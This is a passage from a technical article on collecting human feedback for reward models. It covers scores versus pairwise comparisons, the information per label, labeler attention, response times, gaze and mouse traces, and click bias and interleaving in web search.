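The experiment can't show whether comparing pieces of writing is faster per answer than scoring them. Scoring a tagline took 34 seconds, while comparing two took 50 seconds when there were five pairs and 28 seconds when there were nine.

### The two noise levels

Shah and colleagues also asked which method gives better estimates once a developer has pooled many answers. Suppose $n$ answers are spread evenly over $d$ items. A score is the item's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison reports which item came out ahead after noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ has blurred the difference between them. This is the Thurstone model of 1927, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. For the best possible method of estimation, in the worst case, the squared error per item is

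$$\text{scoring: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparing: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number no larger than 1/4 that gets smaller as the items' qualities spread out relative to the noise. Both errors shrink as $d/n$. Twice as many answers halve them, and twice as many items double them. Collecting more data therefore does not change which method is better (once there is enough for the theorem to hold). The choice depends on the two noise levels and the range of qualities.

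The bounds for comparing are very loose. Even in the most favourable case, with $\kappa$ at 1/4, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 400,000. The theorem can establish that comparing is better only if the noise in scores is at least about nine times the noise in comparisons, and that scoring is better only if the noise in scores is less than 1.4% of the noise in comparisons. Nearly every real task falls in between. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later improved the lower bounds.

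A cruder calculation gives a usable threshold. For a large set of items of nearly equal quality, the estimated difference between two of them has a variance of about $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sigma_o^2\, d/n$ from comparisons and $2\sigma_c^2\, d/n$ from scores. If people compared two items by privately scoring each, the noise of both scores would enter the comparison, so $\sigma_o^2$ would equal $2\sigma_c^2$ and scoring would give the lower variance. For comparisons to give the lower variance from the same number of answers, $\sigma_o^2$ must be at least 36% below $2\sigma_c^2$. When reading is most of the work, the methods should be matched on the number of items read instead, and the required reduction rises to 68% because each comparison requires reading two items.

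If differences between items follow a bell curve, we can convert the error rates in the table into noise levels. In the 2015 figures, comparing items removed about 90% of the noise variance for circles, 68% for piano notes, 47% for ages and 38% for spelling. All four tasks pass the test per answer, though spelling only just does. Per item examined, circles pass easily, piano notes are at the threshold, and ages and spelling fail.

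The pooled results show the same pattern. Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each version and estimated every item's value. For piano notes, comparisons had a lower squared error (0.444) than scores (0.508). For spelling, scores did as well or slightly better (0.350, against 0.358 for comparisons), but comparisons still gave the better ranking, and some uses need only a ranking.

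### How RLHF came to use comparisons

RLHF used comparisons before it was applied to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues had people watch pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games and pick the better behaviour. They found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains. On the robot tasks, reward models that predicted comparisons also worked much better than those that predicted scores, probably because reward sizes varied so much. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), and OpenAI then used rankings to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions.

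Comparisons are also convenient for text because there is no agreed scale for how good a summary is. A developer who collects scores has to train labelers to use the numbers the same way, but a strict labeler and a generous one can still agree on which of two summaries is better.

Ranking several answers at once also reduces the extra reading that pairwise comparison requires. A ranking of nine answers can hold at most 18.5 bits, or about 2 bits per text read, while separate pairs hold at most half a bit per text. Labelers' errors lower both figures. People can also keep only a limited number of texts in mind. Shah and colleagues cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options, but InstructGPT's labelers sometimes ranked nine.

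A ranking compares every answer with every other, which is a good choice of pairs. Shah and colleagues showed that comparing items only with their neighbours in a chain is much less efficient, because errors build up along the chain. In RLHF data, however, labelers compare answers to the same prompt, so different prompts are linked only by the reward model's ability to generalise.

### Bits per hour of labeling

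The earlier estimate of 0.36 bits per label assumes that InstructGPT's labelers share a preference and err independently. Treating two labelers like one film viewer who rates twice gives a lower bound of 0.15 bits. Both numbers are based on a level of agreement that isn't unique to InstructGPT. The researchers on Stiennon's project agreed with one another at a similar rate, about 73% of the time.

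What a label yields per hour depends mostly on how long the material takes to read or watch:

- Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips. At 0.36 bits each, that would be roughly 260 to 430 bits an hour.
- Stiennon's training set of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Even if that means only 2,000 hours, it comes to 32 comparisons and 12 bits an hour.
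- Two chatbot answers of 500 words take about four minutes to read, which gives about 5 bits an hour.

In those four minutes, a labeler could instead have read and rated two answers separately. Each rating would need to carry only 0.18 bits for the two ratings together to match the comparison, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that was right 74% of the time would carry about that much. However, these ratings help to show whether an answer is good enough, while the comparison shows which of two is better.

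A developer also has to decide whether to buy several labels for the same pair. Under the same assumptions, three labelers provide a total of 0.70 bits if they all judge one pair, and 1.07 if each judges a different pair. For training, new pairs are usually the better buy. Repeats are useful for finding out why labelers disagree. If labelers differ from one another but each gives the same answer when asked again later, the cause is probably taste, and a single reward for everyone will fit some of them badly.

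### Labelers who miss the difference

A label says little if the labeler didn't notice what separates the two answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds this into the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in reward that the labeler would find after careful thought, which is preference in the sense of judgement on reflection. The probability $p$ of choosing the first answer then follows

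$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\beta$ is the attention that reaches this particular difference, and $\eta$ is a pull in one direction that doesn't depend on the difference in quality, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. With $\beta$ at 1 and $\eta$ at 0, this is the ordinary formula.

A 50–50 split can mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that hardly anyone noticed. Suppose one of two fluent medical answers gives the wrong dose halfway through. Labelers who skim will split about evenly, and an ordinary reward model trained on their choices will learn not to penalize the wrong dose.

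Buying more labels is an expensive remedy, because at low attention the information in each label falls with the square of $\beta$. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two answers is better, with at most a 5% chance of error, when the true reward gap is 1. Xing's lower bound is 4 labels if $\beta$ is 1 and 325 if it is 0.1, and no number of labels is enough if $\beta$ is zero.

When attention varies between pairs, even unlimited labels can produce the wrong ranking. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The majority is right about every pair, but C's flaw is evidently easier to see next to B than next to A, perhaps because B and C have the same layout. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, and the large majority for B over C raises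 B's score so much that B ranks above A.

The developer can't fix this by estimating attention from the same labels, because the labels depend only on the product $\beta\Delta$. A small gap that everyone sees and a large gap that few see can produce the same votes. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs evidence besides the label, such as how long the labeler took to decide.

Xing looked for signs of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. If each model had a single score, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C would equal A's lead over C, measured in log odds. Among 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation did not fit this rule. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty.

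This is weak evidence about attention. The votes pool many people and prompts, and a model that is better at code than at poetry can break the rule even if everyone reads carefully. Ties were 31% of all votes in the full dataset, and when Xing counted them as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the 5% level. The misfit is also tiny, about 0.0013 bits per vote after a rough correction for noise.

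However, a good fit doesn't show that labelers are attentive. If they favour the longer answer in every pair, or the one with the more confident tone, their votes are as consistent as votes based on quality. A single score per answer then fits the votes perfectly, and the reward model learns to reward length or tone.

A laboratory dataset that Xing reanalysed gives a better idea of how much people differ. In it, 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same true difference varied sixfold. For close pairs, that means a label from the most sensitive participant held up to 36 times as much information as one from the least sensitive. The spread reflects eyesight and effort as well as attention, and judging angles is different from judging prose, but a company that pays every labeler the same per comparison could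 be getting much more information from some than from others.

These results also complicate a common way to reduce the number of labels needed. Because each comparison carries little information, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) has robots choose the questions whose answers are expected to be most informative. If that estimate ignores labelers' attention, a pair with evenly split votes looks ideal because the next vote is hard to predict, even though labelers may be guessing. Xing's argument favours spending the money on helping labelers instead, for example by pointing out where two answers contradict each other, if that makes them pay more attention to the differences that matter.

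### Ratings first, comparisons later

A developer can use both kinds of feedback in the same project. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to find the best few items in a large pool, such as language models or job applicants, on a limited budget. Evaluators can compare two items or give one item a thumbs up or down, which is treated as a comparison with a fixed standard. After each response, an algorithm calculates which question would most reduce the expected loss from picking the wrong items, per unit of money or time.

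The algorithm was tested in simulations with 10 to 160 items. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating was right 75% of the time and cost 1 unit, a comparison was right 85% of the time and cost 2 or 3 units, and the budget was 4 units per item. With 40 items, the algorithm spent the first half of the budget mostly on thumbs ratings, spread almost evenly at first and then concentrated on the better items. It gradually shifted to comparisons, mainly between items near the cutoff. This makes sense because a random comparison early on may involve the two worst items, while thumbs ratings can't separate two items that are both clearly good.

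With thumbs alone, the quality lost by picking the wrong items was 1.3 to 16 times as high as with a mixture of thumbs and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when each comparison cost 2 units. When the cost rose to 3 units, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture.

The assumed accuracies largely explain why the effort a comparison takes, relative to a thumb, matters so much. A thumb that is right 75% of the time carries about 0.19 bits, and a comparison that is right 85% of the time carries 0.39. If a comparison takes twice as much effort as a thumb, it yields about 0.20 bits per thumb's worth of effort. If it takes three times as much, it yields 0.13. For long texts, twice is the natural assumption because a comparison means reading twice as much, so thumbs would add little to this kind of search.

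A much simpler rule, spending half the budget on thumbs and then switching to comparisons, did nearly as well as the full algorithm in some cases. It did worse in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29%, and the other two showed no clear difference. All of these results come from simulated evaluators, but there is some support from real ones. In *Probabilistic Graphical Models for Boosting Cardinal and Ordinal Peer Grading in MOOCs*, Mi and Yeung found that combining a model of scores with a model of comparisons improved predictions of both when students graded each other's work.

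When the goal is only to pick the best items in a pool, the pool's average quality doesn't matter, because raising every item equally doesn't change which are best. Goldberger and Rudi therefore had to stop their algorithm from counting what thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reveal about that average as useful. A developer training a chatbot's reward model may want that information, for example to learn that every answer to a medical question was dangerous and the chatbot should have declined.

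## Response time, gaze and mouse movement during a judgement

When a labeler compares two answers on a screen, software can record how long they take to choose, with no extra effort from them. The standard comparison label shows which answer they prefer but not by how much. Response time could help fill that gap, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that knowing the strength of preferences lets a developer infer others without asking. If a person strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, the developer can infer that they prefer B to C.

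### From evidence to a choice

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain quick decisions between two options, links choices to times. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of it to train reward models. Suppose a labeler is choosing between email drafts A and B, and A's reward is higher by $r$. The model describes the choice in four steps:

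1. The labeler takes in the two drafts. The model treats this "non-decision time" as unrelated to preference.
2. The labeler starts to weigh the drafts, with a running tally of evidence that begins at zero.
3. The tally drifts toward A at an average rate of $r$ per unit of time, while random noise pushes it up and down.
4. If the tally reaches +1, the labeler chooses A. If it reaches −1 first, the labeler chooses B. These limits are the barriers, and the time taken to reach one is the decision time.

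With a large gap, the tally reaches the correct barrier quickly and almost every time. When the gap is small, noise dominates, so the choice is slow and often wrong. The chance of choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-2r})$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap doubled, so a gap of 1 here is equivalent to a gap of 2 in the earlier sections.

The model also gives a simple formula for the gap. Let $Y$ be +1 if the labeler chooses A and −1 if they choose B, and let $T$ be the decision time. At the moment of choice the tally equals $Y$, because the barriers are at +1 and −1. The tally is also the sum of the drift so far, $rT$, and the noise so far. The noise averages zero, so over many repetitions of the same comparison

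$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = r\,\mathbb{E}[T] \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

The reward gap is the average choice divided by the average response time, where choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B as −1. If labelers choose A 98.2% of the time, the average choice is 0.964. If they take 0.482 units of time on average, the gap is 2.

A developer could also estimate the gap from the choices alone, but this is difficult when preferences are strong. When the gap grows from 2 to 4, the share choosing A rises only from 98.2% to 99.97%, while the average decision time falls by almost half.

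### What the clock adds

Sawarni and colleagues calculate how precisely each method estimates the gap. If one comparison is repeated a large number $n$ of times, the variance of the estimate is $\cosh^2 r / n$ for choices alone and $r/(n \tanh r)$ for choices with response times.

| Reward gap | Better answer chosen | Average decision time | Variance factor, choices alone | Variance factor, with times | Comparisons needed without times, relative to with |
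|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 2.38 | 1.31 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 14.2 | 2.07 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 101 | 3.01 | 34 |

When two answers are equally good, response times add no precision. When the gap in quality between them is 2, a developer without response times needs nearly seven times as many comparisons to reach the same precision. Most pairs in chatbot training probably have a smaller gap. If InstructGPT's labelers were right about 84% of the time on every pair, the gap would be about 0.8, and a developer using choices alone would need only about 1.5 times as many comparisons.

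With times, the variance factor is exactly 1 divided by the average decision time. The precision therefore depends only on the total time people spend deciding, and a minute of deliberation reveals the same amount about the size of the gap whether it goes into a few hard choices or many easy ones. If the developer throws the times away, about 85% of that information is lost at a gap of 2. (The time spent reading the answers is extra, and reveals nothing in this model.)

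Response time can also help when the developer only wants to know which answer is better, because it indicates which labels are more reliable. Suppose half of a labeler's pairs have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0.2. Under the model, the labeler is right 79% of the time overall, but 86% of the time when a choice takes 0.25 units of time and only 66% when it takes 1.5. The quick label provides about 0.43 bits of information about which answer is better, and the slow one about 0.08.

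### One label per pair

The formula for the gap requires an average over many repetitions, but labelers on RLHF projects usually judge each pair only once or a few times. A developer could train a second model to predict the average decision time for each pair, then fit the rewards so that the gap multiplied by the predicted time matches the choices. Any error in the predicted times then causes an error in the rewards. If the predicted times are 10% too long, the estimated gaps are 9% too small.

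Sawarni and colleagues reduce this problem with what statisticians call an orthogonal loss. Training minimises the average of

$$\left(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\right)^2$$

where $t$ is the predicted time, $\tilde r$ is a rough first estimate of the gap, made from choices alone, and $r$ is the final estimate. The middle term compares the recorded time with the predicted one. If the predictions are too long, the recorded times will be shorter on average, and the middle term adds back most of what the error took away. With predictions 10% too long and a first estimate 20% too low, the final gap is only 1.8% too small. The remaining error depends on the product of the two initial errors, so two mediocre guesses can produce a good estimate.

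Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, minimise the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}Tr^2 - Yr$. This uses each recorded time directly, so they don't need to predict times. For repeated choices between the same two options, the minimising $r$ is again the average choice divided by the average time.

### Simulated times and real ones

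Most of the favourable evidence comes from simulated people. Sawarni and colleagues simulated every choice and response time, even in a test on Pick-a-Pic, a real collection of AI-generated images. In that test, they scored the images with an existing reward model and used the drift-diffusion model to turn the scores into choices and response times. This is the best case for the method, because the simulated people behave exactly as it assumes.

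Even then, timing improved the estimates of reward size more than the decisions based on them. In a test with 2,000 simulated comparisons, the orthogonal loss cut the squared error of the estimated rewards by 29% to 50%, depending on barrier height. The reward lost by picking the worse option fell by only 14% to 20%.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, studied a bandit problem, in which an algorithm chooses what to ask a person next and has to find the best option within a limited amount of the person's time. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's choices and response times in three datasets, including one in which 31 people compared 17 snacks with a reference snack ten times each. They then used the fitted models to simulate the answers in the bandit tests. Using response times as well as choices reduced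 errors on all three datasets. Asking mainly about pairs the person valued about equally, a natural strategy when choices are the only signal, did worse than spreading questions more evenly, partly because such pairs take longer to answer.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on real choices and response times from an experiment in which people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. For each person, they trained the model on 100 choices and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Adding response times to the choices improved the predictions and raised the estimates of people's patience. This is good evidence that response times contain usable information about preferences, at least when the options are a few numbers on a screen.

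### Ranking by speed within one annotator

Response times are hard to compare between people because some people are more cautious than others. In the drift-diffusion model, a more cautious person has higher barriers, so they take longer and choose more consistently. Li, Zhang and colleagues also used a dataset about gambles on food, in which the fitted barriers of the 42 people ranged from 0.7 to 2.5. When two options are equally attractive, the model's average decision time is the square of the barrier, which is about half a second for the least cautious person and six seconds for the most cautious.

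This could badly mislead a developer. A person with a barrier of 0.5 who faces a gap of 0.2 takes 0.25 units of time on average, the same as a person with a barrier of 1 who faces a gap of 4, but the first is right 55% of the time and the second almost always. A company that pays labelers per comparison gives them a reason to hurry, and would then mistake their quick answers for strong preferences.

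Kaufmann and colleagues therefore use only the order of response times within each annotator's work, not the size of the differences. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster ones. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. A comparison with no others to rank against counts just as it does in ordinary training.

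In tests with simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank matched the standard Bradley–Terry method with 61% to 83% of the data, though each run's full training set had only 50 comparisons. The benefit was smallest when a drift-diffusion model generated the times, because they were noisier. In that case, ResponseRank's accuracy with all the data was 77.7%, against 76.3% for the standard method. Ranking all the simulated annotators' times together gave 69.9%, worse than ignoring the times.

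Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of language model answers in which four people judged each pair. They used several measures of preference strength in training and scored the models on RewardBench 2, a separate test.

| How the method ranked comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (standard method) | 52.6 |
| In random order | 47.7 |
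| By recorded annotation time | 47.2 |
| By strength the annotator stated | 53.2 |
| By agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

The real annotation times worked no better than a random order, even though the method compared only answers of similar length by the same annotator. The successful language result came from agreement between annotators, which let the reward model match the standard method with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement requires four judgements per pair, so replacing 1,000 ordinary labels would take 2,800 judgements on 700 pairs.

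### Why timing fails on long texts

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times failed because they included the time MultiPref's annotators spent answering questions about each answer's qualities and justifying their preferences. A simpler task might give better results, but reading time alone could still hide the signal. Non-decision time averaged 0.37 seconds in the snack data, whereas reading two 500-word answers takes four minutes. Someone who takes 10% longer than usual to read them adds 24 seconds, enough to mask a one-second difference in how long the final decision takes.

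Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks. Their loss is robust to small errors in the developer's estimate of this time, but in these tasks the error could be many times longer than the decision. Starting the clock after the labeler has scrolled through both answers might reduce the error, although people also form preferences while they read.

Distraction also causes errors. Suppose 99 decisions take two seconds each and one takes ten minutes because the labeler answered the phone. The average time rises from two seconds to eight, and the estimated reward gap falls to a quarter of its true size. Li, Zhang and colleagues list crowdworkers' varying focus as a limitation, and they removed responses faster than 0.2 seconds or far slower than average before fitting the snack data. ResponseRank is less sensitive to such outliers because one very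 slow response can only move that comparison to the bottom of a ranking.

Response time also can't correct a judgement that is confidently wrong. The gap between two answers in the drift-diffusion model reflects which one labelers consistently choose, even if that answer is incorrect. If labelers quickly choose a medical answer with the wrong dose, their speed makes the mistake look like a strong preference. Response time is more useful for catching labelers who didn't read the answers. Someone who compares two 500-word answers in 20 seconds can't have read both.

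### Where people look and point

The total time a labeler spends comparing two answers can indicate how strong their preference is, and how they split that time can indicate which answer they prefer. People tend to read further into an answer they like and spend longer on it. An extra minute spent on one answer therefore means something different from an extra minute spent going back and forth between the two.

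*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) added eye-tracking features to reward models and improved their accuracy on existing preference datasets. The paper compared several models that generate eye-tracking data, so the gaze data seems to have been predicted rather than recorded from the people who judged the texts. Predicted gaze may help a reward model account for what readers generally notice. But if a program computes it from the text alone, it adds no information about a particular person's preference beyond what is already in the text.

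Chang and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk choose topics they wanted to learn about, ask at least three questions on each, and read the answers for at least 90 seconds in total. In 695 of the tasks, the workers saw answers from two language models side by side and had to say which they preferred. Every tenth of a second, the website logged the mouse's position and an estimate, from the worker's webcam, of where they were looking. The final dataset covers 59 workers.

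The researchers turned these traces into features such as the time spent on each answer and the furthest point reached in it. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which answer the worker had preferred.

| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55–56% |
| Selected features, without the mouse | 60.9% |
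| Selected features, without gaze | 62.7% |
| Selected features, mouse and gaze | 64.2% |
| All features, without selection | 60.7% |

The improvement from 55% to 64% is probably overstated. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features by training on all the data, including the choices they later used to test the model. Without that selection, accuracy was 60.7%. Some features also covered the time when workers were answering the questions below the text, so part of the signal may come from giving a judgement, which ordinary users rarely do.

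If errors are equally likely in both directions, 60.7% accuracy provides about 0.03 bits per comparison and 64% about 0.06, while the worker's own label provides a full bit about what they chose. However, traces can be collected from many more users. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Out of 1,000 users, that is at most 10 to 30 bits, and 1,000 traces at 0.03 bits each would provide about 30. This assumes that the method works as well in ordinary chats, where people see one answer at a time. In a smaller test on 248 single answers, the model predicted whether workers preferred the current answer or the previous one with 63% accuracy, against 52% from text.

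The mouse was more useful than the webcam, mainly because of scrolling. Workers had to move the pointer to a long answer's text box to read it, so the pointer followed their gaze. With short answers, the pointer and gaze were only weakly related, and the random forest relied more on gaze. Phones have no pointer, though a developer could still log scrolling.

Length and layout affect the traces too. Workers read the left answer faster than the right one and focused on different parts of an answer depending on which side it was on, and some barely read the answers. A model trained on traces from one screen design may therefore learn patterns that disappear when the design changes.

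### From better predictions to better answers

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Source of preferences | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | 0.11 |
| Predictions from text | 0.12 |
| Predictions with mouse and gaze | 0.19 |
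| Predictions with mouse, without gaze | 0.35 |

Mouse data nearly tripled the gain over text, but the most accurate predictor, which also used gaze, produced a much smaller gain. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Another surprise is that predictions of the workers' choices worked better than the choices themselves. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the random forest's confidence scores. A modified training method used these scores to give more weight to confident predictions. The workers' choices had no such scores, so the researchers used ordinary training for them. The result supports the idea that strength of preference is worth measuring, but it doesn't show that mouse movements can replace labels, because the random forest needed the workers' labels to learn how movements relate to choices.

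Such a reward model also can't score most of the answers a language model writes during reinforcement learning, because it needs a reader's movements as input and nobody reads them. Developers would have to show each new batch of answers to users, or train an ordinary reward model on the predicted preferences.

### The privacy cost of recording

Recording these traces takes little of a person's time but can be intrusive. A log of someone's pointer position every tenth of a second shows which sentences they lingered on or returned to, and some of those sentences will be about their health or relationships, because people ask chatbots about both. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, stored no video and removed worker identities from the published data. They warn that results like theirs could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without asking.

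Webcam gaze is the hardest of these signals to justify. Workers had to start each session with a calibration, holding their head inside a box on the screen. Adding gaze raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points over the mouse alone and did not improve the trained models. A time stamp on each paid comparison reveals far less about the worker, and companies that log when labelers submit their work already have it.

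## Clicks and abandonment in web search

A search engine can log which results people click during ordinary searches and use those clicks as labels, without taking any extra time from users. But clicks depend partly on a result's position, because people see the top of the list more often than the bottom and expect the best result to come first.

### Who looks where

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used an eye-tracker to find out what people look at before they click. They recruited 34 students at Cornell University and got usable eye data from 29. The students used Google to answer the same ten questions. Five involved finding a particular page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses, and five involved finding a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic.

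Students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. That could mean that Google usually put the better result first, or that students favoured whatever came first. To separate these explanations, Joachims and colleagues recruited another 22 students and split them into three groups. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and the third saw the whole page in reverse. When asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected any manipulation. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their titles and extracts looked.

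The table combines the normal and swapped groups. It covers the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Judges' view | Clicked the first result | Clicked the second result |
|---|---|---|
| First is more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second is more relevant | 15 | 9 |

When the second result was better, students still clicked the first in 15 of 24 cases. The counts are small, but the effect appeared in both groups. A longer article on the same experiments, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), reports that chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand in each group.

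The 2005 paper calls this "trust bias" and attributes it to trust in Google. The 2007 article concludes only that position influences clicks, and suggests trust as a possible reason. That caution seems right, because students who clicked the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time, so some may have taken the first result that seemed good enough.

Clicks also depend on what else is on the page. Students who saw the reversed order looked further down, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But they still clicked on less relevant results, whose average rank by the judges slipped from 2.10 to 2.45 (1 is the most relevant). A mediocre result can therefore get clicks that it wouldn't get if the other results were better.

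### Clicked results against skipped ones

A click is therefore poor evidence that a result is good. If the top two results are equally likely to be the better one, the counts above imply that the first is better in about 60% of the cases where it is clicked. The second is better in about 87% of the cases where it is clicked, because most people who click it have looked at the first and passed it over.

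Joachims and colleagues proposed a rule called "click > skip above", which treats a clicked result as preferred to every unclicked result ranked above it. If someone clicks results 1, 3 and 5, the inferred preferences are 3 over 2, and 5 over both 2 and 4. The click on result 1 gives no preference because no result ranks above it.

They compared this rule and several others with the judges' preferences. The figures below show how often each rule agreed with a judge.

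| Rule | Normal order, first experiment | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats skipped results above it | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| The same, using only the last click | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| A clicked result beats the unclicked one just below | 84.1% | 70.0% |
| A later click beats an earlier click | 67.2% | 28.6% |

In the first experiment, two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, so skip-above came fairly close to what another judge would have provided. Skip-above also held up when the order of the results was reversed. That matters more than the exact percentage, because a rule that works only when the ranking is already good can't do much to improve it.

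The rule that a clicked result is preferred to the unclicked one just below it appears slightly more accurate than skip-above under the normal order, but much of that accuracy comes from Google's ranking. The rule would be right 62.4% of the time even for a user who always clicked the first result without reading any. It also always agrees with the existing order, whereas skip-above always contradicts it.

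The judges make errors too. If they err independently, as assumed earlier for InstructGPT's labelers, each is right about 94% of the time and a skip-above preference is right about 85% of the time. Such a preference carries 0.38 bits of information, close to the 0.36 bits in an InstructGPT label. A free signal can therefore be fairly informative when a developer chooses the right comparisons. But search results are probably easier to judge than long answers, so the similarity doesn't show that clicks are as good as labels for training a chatbot.

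The average search produced 1.37 of these preferences, although preferences from the same search overlap. They all concern results near the top of the page, and an excellent page on which everyone clicks the first result produces none. The participants were young, well educated and experienced with search engines, and Joachims and colleagues warn that less proficient users might behave quite differently.

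People also decide what to click before they have opened the page. In the second experiment, skip-above agreed with judges 83.1% of the time when they judged titles and extracts, and 78.2% when they judged the pages. The gap is within the margin of error but in the expected direction, since a misleading title can draw clicks to a page that isn't worth opening. Clicks are therefore closer to momentary liking than to considered judgement.

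### Interleaving two rankings

Search companies usually run an A/B test to find out which of two ranking methods is better overall. Half the users get each method, and the company compares a measure such as clicks per search. These measures, called absolute click metrics, respond weakly to quality. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the order of Google's results, clicks per search fell only from 0.80 to 0.64. Real improvements change a ranking's quality far less than reversing it does.

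Interleaving gives every user a mixture of both rankings instead. One common version works like two captains picking teams:

1. A coin toss decides which ranking picks first.
2. That ranking adds its top result to the list, and the other adds its highest result that isn't there yet.
3. The two steps repeat until the page is full.
4. Each click counts as a point for the ranking that picked the clicked result.

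The coin tosses give both rankings equally good positions on average, so people's habit of clicking near the top favours neither. Each person also chooses among results from both rankings on the same page, so differences between users and between searches don't bias the comparison.

Interleaving needs less traffic than an A/B test, as an invented example shows. If 60% of searches lead to a click with the old ranking and 61% with the new one, an A/B test needs about 38,000 searches before that difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. If 55% of clicks in an interleaved list go to results that the new ranking picked, the difference from an even split reaches the same threshold after 400 clicks, or about 660 searches.

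Filip Radlinski and colleagues tested interleaving in 2008 on the search engine of an online archive of scientific papers and found it substantially more accurate and more sensitive than absolute measures. Olivier Chapelle and colleagues then extended the evidence to two large commercial search engines in *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012), which compares interleaving with human relevance judgements and other measures of behaviour. For shopping searches, *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity over A/B tests across ten online experiments. In this field, that usually means reaching the same confidence with one sixtieth of the traffic. The interleaving results also correlated strongly with those of the A/B tests, so the gain didn't come from measuring something unrelated.

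Interleaving removes the advantage of position but not of a catchy title. It is also hard to apply to chatbots, because alternating sentences from two answers would not produce a useful one. The nearest equivalent is to compare two whole answers side by side.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being seen

Developers can't interleave results in logs they have already collected, but *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Thorsten Joachims, Adith Swaminathan and Tobias Schnabel, 2016) describes a correction that works on old logs. The method learns a ranking that puts clicked results near the top. It divides each click's weight by its propensity, the probability that the user saw the result, so clicks with a low propensity count for more than they would in the ordinary version, which weights all clicks equally.

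Suppose everyone sees the first position on a page, but only 20% of people see the sixth. A search engine shows result A in the first position and result B in the sixth, 1,000 times each. Of the people who see A, 40% click it, and of the people who see B, 50% click it.

| | People who see it | Clicks | Weight per click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A, first place | 1,000 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
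| Result B, sixth place | 200 | 100 | 5 | 500 |

The raw counts make A look four times as popular as B. After weighting, B comes out ahead, as it should.

The price of the correction is more noise. If $p$ is the share of viewers who would click a result and $q$ is the chance that they see it, each time the search engine shows the result it adds $1/q$ to the total with probability $pq$, and nothing otherwise. The average is $p$, which is correct, and the variance is

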